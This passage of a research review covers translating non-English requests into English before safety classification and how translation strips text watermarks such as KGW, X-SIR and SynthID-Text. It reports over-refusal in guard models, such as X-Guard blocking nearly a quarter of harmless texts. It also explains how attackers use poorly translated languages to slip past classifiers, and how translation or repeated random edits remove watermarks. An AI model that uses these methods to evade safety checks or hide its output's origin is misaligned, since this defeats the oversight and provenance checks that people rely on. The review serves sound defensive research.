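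Some messages mix languages, so there is no single language to identify. When a prompt combines questions in several languages, X-Guard translates them one at a time. On 100 such prompts, half of them harmless, it was right 83% of the time, compared with 62% for Llama Guard 3. Llama Guard doesn't officially support any of the five languages in that test, so its lower score may have little to do with the mixing. Lemofouet and colleagues point out that mixing languages is normal in African conversation, so developers can't treat it on its own as a sign of an attack.

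A chat model may also partly understand a language that the translator can't handle. Tumbuka, which Abdullahi and colleagues had to drop from their test, may be an example. An automatic quality score for Google Translate's versions of the conversations averaged 0.4% in Tumbuka and over 92% in each of the ten other languages. The scoring model may be unreliable in Tumbuka, and a safety pipeline would translate into English, not from it, but such a low score suggests that the translator handles Tumbuka poorly. If the developer lets Tumbuka requests through unchecked, attackers can use the language to avoid the check, but blocking all Tumbuka requests would shut out the people who speak it. The developer could fall back on a multilingual classifier, though it may not work in Tumbuka either.

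Even a fluent translation can lose local meaning. *LionGuard 2* (2025) describes a classifier for Singapore that flagged unsafe content with local slang and acronyms that OpenAI's moderation classifier had missed. A translator that doesn't know the slang may translate it literally, leaving an English classifier nothing to flag. Upadhayay and Behzadan acknowledge that X-Guard struggles with slang and culturally specific harms. According to Lemofouet and colleagues, Ge and colleagues developed a method for preserving toxicity in translation and demonstrated it on Singlish, the English-based mixed speech of Singapore.

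### Asking the model to think in English

Instead of using a separate translator, a developer can tell the model to think in English before answering in the user's language. Wang and colleagues tested such an instruction with ChatGPT on XSafety. It worked best in Russian, where the rate of unsafe answers dropped from 13.0% to 2.7%. *Testing and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2024), which covers the same method, reports that the new answers resembled ChatGPT's English ones, for example by opening with an apology.

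This approach adds little delay and can handle slang the model can translate. However, the model may not follow the instruction, and there is no English text for a separate classifier to check. The approach also depends on the model being safer in English. The results are for a 2023 model, and newer models may benefit less.

Requiring the model to answer in English, rather than only translating the request for checking, can make attacks more successful. In *IndicSafeEval* (2026), which tested jailbreaks based on persuasion, an instruction to always respond in English raised the average attack success rate from 68.89% to 82.22%. The model may have been less cautious in English, or it may have written more complete harmful answers. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) mentions newer defences that use English for the safety decision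 but require an answer in the user's language.

### What honest users pay

One drawback of this defence is that it delays replies to people who write in languages such as Hausa or Thai, most of whom are not attacking anything. A translation model generates its output token by token, so at 100 tokens a second, a 300-token request takes three seconds to translate. Some classifiers that process the original text are far faster. *Opir* (2026) describes compact models, including a multilingual one, that can process a text of moderate length in under 10 milliseconds.

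If the system translates a request only to check it, the model can start answering the original while the translator works, and the system can hold the answer until the check finishes. If the model has to answer the English version, it can't start until the translation is ready, and the user also has to wait for the answer to be translated.

Translation's effect on answer quality depends on how well the model writes the user's language. Azime and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol rate models' answers out of 100 for language quality. Gemma 4 31B averaged 46.8 in ten African languages and 73.5 in English, while GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 86.2 and 99.0. Gemma's users might get better answers if a good translator put their requests into English and its answers back into their language. Luna's users have less to gain, and a poor translator could make their answers worse.

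False refusals may be the biggest drawback of translating first. X-Guard blocked nearly a quarter of harmless non-English texts. A multilingual classifier would not necessarily do better, since the smaller HaloGuard blocked about two thirds of harmless Hindi prompts in a different test.

### When translation is worth using

Translating requests into English can do little to improve the safety of the strongest models. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had perfect safety scores in all four languages tested, including English. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.65 in English and averaged 0.53 across all four languages, which implies an average of about 0.49 in the other three.

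The same split between strong and weak models appears among agent guards, which check each action an AI agent proposes, such as sending an email. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) translated only the user's request in 1,220 test cases. When requests were in Amharic rather than English, Nemotron Nano 9B caught 7.4 percentage points fewer attacks, and the larger Nemotron 3.5 30B blocked 5.0 points more harmless actions. Gemini 3.8 Flash's verdicts didn't change in any of the five languages. It also gave the same verdicts on the original cases when it couldn't see the request, so translating the request back into English could not have helped it.

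In a control experiment by Demirkiran and Ernstberger, rewording requests in English changed the verdicts of general-purpose guards by at most 1.4 percentage points more than trivial changes in spacing did. A faithful translation that differs from the user's text only in wording should therefore have little effect on the verdicts, although the study did not test translation as a defence.

Abdullahi and colleagues' results suggest how much a weaker classifier could gain from translation. With the rules in English, the guard model DynaGuard had an F1 of 82.1 on the original English conversations and 67.8 on the African-language versions. Perfect translation back into English would therefore recover roughly 14 points, and a real translator would recover less.

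Translating requests into English before checking them suits languages that have good translators but little safety data. Suppose a multilingual classifier catches 80% of harmful requests in a language and an English one catches 95%. Translating first catches more only if the translation preserves the harm in more than 84% of those requests (0.80 / 0.95). X-Guard's average of at most 68% would fall short, but that average covers 132 languages, so a developer would need to measure detection and false alarms in each one.

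## Why translation removes text watermarks

A text watermark disappears when the words change, whereas a harmful request is still harmful in different words. Researchers have tried tying the watermark to something that translation preserves, and translating the text back before testing it.

### Counting green tokens

The standard design is KGW, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023. Before the model picks each token, the software combines the preceding token, or the last few, with a secret key and uses the result to seed a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The software then adds a constant δ to the score of every green token.

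Setting δ to 2, a common choice, multiplies a green token's odds against a red one by e², or about 7.4. Suppose the model gives "big" a probability of 60% and "large" 40%, and only "large" is green. The adjustment raises the probability of "large" to (0.4 × 7.4) / (0.4 × 7.4 + 0.6), or 83%. It makes almost no difference when only one word fits, as after "Los" in "Los Angeles", so the watermark builds up only where more than one word is plausible.

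A detector that has the key can recreate the split at every position and count the green tokens, without running the language model. It then computes

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

where T is the number of tokens, G is the number of green ones and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. Ordinary text contains about γT green tokens by chance, and the denominator is the standard deviation of that count.

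When γ is 0.25, 200 tokens of ordinary text contain about 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 6.12. A watermarked text of the same length with 110 green tokens has a z-score of (110 − 50) / 6.12, or 9.8. Detectors often use a threshold of 4, which takes 75 green tokens to pass. About one in 30,000 ordinary texts should pass it.

Now suppose someone translates the text into 200 tokens of Spanish. The translator chooses words to fit the meaning, with no information about the split, so each token has about a one in four chance of being green. If 52 of them are green, z is 0.3 and the text looks unmarked. This happens whether or not the translator meant to remove the watermark.

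Translating the text back into English restores some of the original words, but a restored word carries the watermark only if the words that seeded its split are also restored. Suppose 80% of the tokens are restored, independently of one another. In a scheme with one fixed split for the whole text, 80% of the positions still carry the watermark. The share falls to 64% (0.8²) if one preceding token seeds the split, and to 33% (0.8⁵) if four do.

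*ChainMark* (2026) compared this kind of calculation with real translations of 300 watermarked texts into French, German, Russian and Chinese and back. When a share d of the tokens changed, the texts kept at least (1 − d)² of their original z, so the simple formula somewhat underestimated the remaining z. By that formula, changing 29% of the tokens halves z. One version of the watermark kept 23% to 27% of its z after a round trip through Chinese, which would reduce a z of 9.8 to about 2.5.

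### The first tests across languages

The first systematic test was *Can Watermarks Survive Translation?*, by He, Zhou and colleagues. They had two models with 7 billion parameters continue 500 English prompts under three watermarks, then used GPT-3.5 to translate the results into Chinese, Japanese, French and German. Besides KGW, they tested UW, which leaves the average probability of each word unchanged, and SIR, which chooses the split according to the meaning of the preceding text.

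"Can Watermarks Survive Translation?" defines cross-lingual consistency as a watermark's ability to keep its strength in another language. It measures this by the correlation between a text's watermark scores before and after translation, and by the relative error, which is the average change in the score as a percentage of the original. A fall from 9.8 to 0.3 is a relative error of 97%.

| Watermark | Correlation, Baichuan | Correlation, Llama 2 | Relative error, Baichuan | Relative error, Llama 2 |
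|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 0.05 | 0.10 | 93% | 90% |
| UW | 0.14 | 0.19 | 98% | 97% |
| SIR | 0.28 | 0.21 | 90% | 84% |

The low correlations mean that a strongly watermarked English text was hardly more likely than a weakly watermarked one to have a high score after translation. Watermarks did not consistently survive better in languages similar to English. For KGW on Baichuan, the relative error was 98% in French and 87% in Chinese, although French shares an alphabet and many words with English.

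The team also measured detection when the model writes its answer in a pivot language, such as Chinese, and a translator then puts it into English. The AUROC was 0.61 for KGW, 0.54 for UW and 0.67 for SIR. The team's abstract calls this random guessing, which is fair for UW but too strong for SIR. Detection held up better when the model wrote in English and the text was translated into the pivot language and back, because this restored some of the original watermarked phrases, which don't exist when the answer is first written in the pivot language.

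The translated answers scored no worse than the originals on an automatic measure of overlap with reference answers, and the translated summaries scored better. This is probably because Baichuan writes better in Chinese than in English, so other models may not show the same advantage.

### Giving translations the same colour

A watermark survives translation only if green words become other green words. He et al. identified two conditions for this. A word and its translation must be on the same list, so that if "dog" is green, "perro" is too. The text before "perro" must also seed the same lists as the text before "dog".

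SIR partly meets the second condition. A separate model turns the preceding text into numbers that represent its meaning, and texts with similar meanings produce similar splits of the vocabulary. Zhiwei He and colleagues used a multilingual version of that model so that an English passage and its Chinese translation would produce similar splits.

Their own method, X-SIR, adds the first condition. It links each pair of translations in a bilingual dictionary if both are tokens in the model's vocabulary, then gives all the tokens in a linked group the same bias. In Chinese and Japanese, and in the pivot-language test, this raised AUROC by an average of 0.22 over SIR. In French and German, it improved the correlation but not the relative error.

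X-SIR can only link words that are single tokens. GPT-2's tokenizer, for example, splits "perro" into two pieces, neither of which is in a dictionary, so X-SIR could not group it with "dog". He et al. recognised this limit. *Is Multilingual LLM Watermarking Truly Multilingual?* (Mohamed and Gubri, 2025) found that as few as 0.13% of the dictionary's Hebrew words were single tokens. Across three models, watermarks were weaker in languages with fewer whole-word tokens.

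Mohamed and Gubri extended X-SIR's dictionary to 17 languages, used Aya-23-8B to generate watermarked English text, and translated it with Google Translate. They also added the same word groups to KGW. Each cell below gives the average AUROC, followed by the share of watermarked texts detected when 1% of unmarked texts are wrongly flagged.

| Languages | KGW | KGW with word groups | X-SIR |
|---|---|---|---|
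| High-resource: French, German, Italian, Spanish, Portuguese | 0.73, 23% | 0.79, 31% | 0.79, 16% |
| Medium-resource: Polish, Dutch, Russian, Hindi, Korean, Japanese | 0.69, 19% | 0.75, 26% | 0.72, 13% |
| Low-resource: Bengali, Persian, Vietnamese, Hebrew, Ukrainian, Tamil | 0.67, 15% | 0.74, 22% | 0.69, 11% |

Mohamed and Gubri defined these groups themselves, and Persian, for example, counts as medium-resource by its share of the web. Plain KGW still did better than chance after translation, possibly because names, numbers and punctuation carry over. X-SIR, which was designed to survive translation, ranked texts slightly better than KGW on average. But it detected fewer watermarked texts at a strict threshold, which is needed when false accusations matter most.

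It is also unclear how much of X-SIR's performance comes from the dictionary. When Mohamed and Gubri removed one language at a time from the original set, the AUROC in that language barely changed on average, and it rose in 17 of 32 cases. But the word groups raised KGW's AUROC by about 0.06 in each row of the table.

### Paraphrase, direction and summaries

*Uncovering the Hidden Threat of Text Watermarking from Users with Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (Al Ghanim, Xue and colleagues, February 2025) tested four watermarks in English, Arabic, Chinese and Indonesian. All four were easy to detect before translation. After translation, the AUROC fell as low as 0.55 for KGW and 0.57 for Unigram, which uses one fixed split of the vocabulary into green and red words. With a fixed split, a word that reappears in the text keeps its colour, but its translation into Spanish or Arabic has its own colour.

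X-SIR held up best, and detection was better after translation into English than out of it. Al Ghanim and colleagues attribute this difference to X-SIR's word groups containing more English words that belong together. They measured each attack on only 100 texts, so small differences between languages mean little.

They also found that X-SIR lowered text quality, which He and colleagues had not found. GPT-4o mini rated X-SIR's watermarked texts as equal to or better than unmarked ones in 26% to 35% of cases, compared with 47% to 57% for KGW. But they had set X-SIR's bias to twice its original strength, so both results could be right if X-SIR harms quality only at higher settings.

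*CLSA* (Ganesan, October 2025) ran a more severe test, measuring detection after a text had been both translated and summarised. The AUROC for X-SIR was about 0.98 on unaltered text, 0.827 after paraphrasing, 0.823 in the pivot-language test and 0.53 after translation and summarising.

Length accounts for part of the drop. The summaries had 15% to 25% as many tokens as the originals, and if the proportion of green tokens stays the same, z falls in proportion to the square root of the length. A 200-token text with 110 green tokens has a z of 9.8, while a 40-token text with 22 has a z of 4.4. The rest of the drop must come from rewriting. Ganesan argues that translation and summarising weaken the watermark more together than either does alone, but did not test summarising within one language, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

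The study is also small, with one author and 300 test texts in each of five languages, and it hardly measured the quality of the summaries. A summary a fifth as long as the original may be enough for someone spreading a false news story, but it would be much less useful to a student who has to hand in a full essay.

### Translating suspect text back

If translation hides a watermark, translating the text again may bring some of it back. Al Ghanim and colleagues suggested translating non-English text into English before testing it for a watermark. Mohamed and Gubri built a detector called STEAM on the same idea. It works with any watermark and doesn't change how the model writes.

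The language the model originally wrote in is unknown during detection, so STEAM chooses from 133 candidates. It translates the suspect text into a few of them at random and computes z for each version. It then uses the results to predict which other languages would give a high z, on the assumption that languages with similar grammar and sounds have similar scores. After at most 20 translations, it keeps the highest z.

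Taking the highest of many scores creates two problems. First, the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of tests. If each of 20 independent tests had a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 18%, so the threshold has to be set for the highest score rather than a typical one. Second, ordinary text in some languages does not contain the expected share of green tokens. In Mohamed and Gubri's Tamil texts, the Llama 3 tokenizer broke characters into such small fragments that one token made up 21.5% of all tokens.

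Suppose a watermark has one fixed split with γ at 0.25, and that Tamil token happens to be green. A human-written text of 200 tokens would contain about 82 green tokens, 43 of them copies of that token. Its z would be about 5.3, above the usual threshold of 4, so it would be wrongly flagged as watermarked. STEAM avoids this by replacing γ with the share of green tokens in 500 human-written texts in each language, measured with the same secret key.

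STEAM's AUROC averaged about 0.975 on the 17 test languages and was almost the same for the high-, medium- and low-resource groups. Using a different translation system from the attacker's had little effect. Adding a second translation to the attack lowered the average to 0.884.

Detection is less reliable than these figures suggest. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, STEAM caught 55% to 59% of the translated texts in each group, far more than KGW or X-SIR, but still missed more than 40%. At that rate, a university checking 10,000 essays written by people would also make about 100 false accusations.

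Mohamed and Gubri report an AUROC of 0.967 even after removing the text's original language from the list, and they credit related languages for it. This result is hard to explain, because elsewhere in the paper, translating watermarked English directly into another language left KGW with an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.77. They also say in their list of limitations that STEAM performs comparably to existing methods on unsupported languages. Until someone repeats the test, it is safer to assume that STEAM needs the original language.

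STEAM does not defend against paraphrasing. It also uses up to 20 translations per text, which is a lot for a platform that screens every post, so it is better suited to checking a text that someone already has reason to suspect.

### SynthID-Text in Gemini

Most of these watermarks exist only in research, but Google uses its own, SynthID-Text, in Gemini. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes how it picks each token by a small tournament. In a three-round version, the model draws eight candidate tokens in its usual way. The previous four tokens in the text and a secret key determine three functions that each assign every token a 0 or a 1. The candidates compete in pairs, with one function deciding each round, and the winner goes into the text. The detector averages these values over the whole text, which should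 give about 0.5 for ordinary text and a higher number for watermarked text.

The tournament can leave the probability of each word unchanged on average. In a trial with about 20 million Gemini responses, users' approval ratings for watermarked and unmarked answers were practically the same. But like KGW's lists, the tournament's scores depend on exact tokens. Each score depends on a token and the four before it, and translation replaces all five.

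Google DeepMind's *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024) warned that the detector's confidence scores "can be greatly reduced" by translation or thorough rewriting, and Google repeats the warning in its developer documentation. Dathathri and colleagues write that SynthID-Text performs consistently across languages, but they are comparing it with detectors trained to recognise AI writing, which do badly in languages missing from their training data. Their claim applies to text in whichever language the model wrote it, and does not cover text translated afterwards.

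Han, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google’s SynthID*, independently tested the method on a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Heavier paraphrasing lowered the AUROC from 1.00 to 0.91. Back-translation also weakened the watermark, by an amount that varied with the pivot language. Texts translated through Japanese kept slightly more of the watermark than those translated through Italian, so closeness to English did not fully explain the variation. They found that poorer translations did more damage. All these texts were translated back into English, so the results provide little evidence about text left in another language.

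Han and colleagues then combined SynthID-Text with SIR, so that part of the signal depends on meaning. Their hybrid, SynGuard, had F1 scores 11.1% higher on average across the attacks they tried. *DenMark* (2026) reports even better results for a semantic watermark on diffusion language models, which fill in a text over several passes rather than writing it from left to right. After a round trip through Chinese, it detected about 95% of texts from one model at a false-alarm rate of 1%. On a second model, it detected 95% and 99% of texts from two datasets, compared with 69% and 57% for a version of KGW. Meaning-based watermarks can evidently survive a good round trip, but this is an easier test than one-way translation because many of the original words come back.

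Outsiders cannot repeat any of these tests on Gemini itself. In *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, a 2026 thread on Google's developer forum, one reply said that text from the Gemini API had no watermark, and a later reply corrected this, saying it did. Another reply said that no public tool can check for it. The open-source detector works only for people who run their own model with their own key. Google could translate suspect text back before testing it, but nobody outside the company can run that test or measure how well it would work.

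### Whether any watermark can resist rewriting

X-SIR, SynGuard and DenMark are all based on the idea that a better-designed watermark would be harder to remove. In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) argue that there is a limit to how much better design can help. They call a watermark strong if no attacker with realistic computing power can remove it without making the text significantly worse, and weak if it resists only a specified set of changes. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions.

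The first assumption is that the attacker can judge a text's quality, meaning how well it answers the original prompt. The second is that the attacker can make small random changes that have some chance of preserving quality, and that enough of these changes can turn any good answer into any other. The attacker makes a change, keeps it if the answer is still as good, and repeats.

The proof relies on the detector having a low false-alarm rate, which means it must classify most good answers as unmarked. After enough random changes, the text is effectively a random good answer, unrelated to the model's original answer and to the secret key. The detector therefore flags it only as often as it flags unmarked text. If that rate is 1%, the attack succeeds 99% of the time, however the watermark is designed.

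The second assumption fails when a prompt has only one good answer, because the attack has no other good answer to move to. But such an answer cannot carry a watermark either, because the model has no choice of words. Zhang and colleagues also tried the attack on three existing watermarks. KGW's average z-score fell from 6.2 to 1.6, and GPT-4 rated the altered texts only slightly worse than the originals.

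Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, tested whether the two assumptions hold in practice. The best automatic judge of quality had an F1 of 77% when compared with human judgements, so errors pile up over hundreds of changes. They also tested whether the text becomes unrelated to its starting point. They took two answers to the same prompt, altered one of them up to 1,000 times, and asked a language model which of the two the altered text came from. With help from stronger models on the hardest cases, it chose correctly every time. The attacks removed the watermark in 26% of cases, but in only about 10% after people had rejected the texts that had become worse.

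The removal rates are better evidence than the test of origins, because translation removes the green-list watermark even though anyone who reads both languages can still match the translation to its original. However, those rates come from gradual editing within one language, with 2025 models as judges. Zhang and colleagues expected their assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improve.

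Their theorem covers changes to a text's meaning as well as its wording, though it is often taken to be only about rewording. Zhang and colleagues stress that their attack does not preserve meaning. An attacker who needs an essay does not care whether it makes the same points, as long as it would get the same grade. A translator does have to preserve meaning, so a watermark carried by the meaning could in principle survive every faithful translation and still fail against an attacker who is willing to change what the text says. Zhang and colleagues would call this a weak watermark, and their proof does not rule it out.

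Proposed uses for weak watermarks include making cheating less convenient and keeping AI-written text out of the data that trains new models. Translation interferes with the second use even when nobody is trying to hide anything. If someone publishes a Spanish version of a watermarked English article, a filter that counts green tokens will most likely classify it as human writing.
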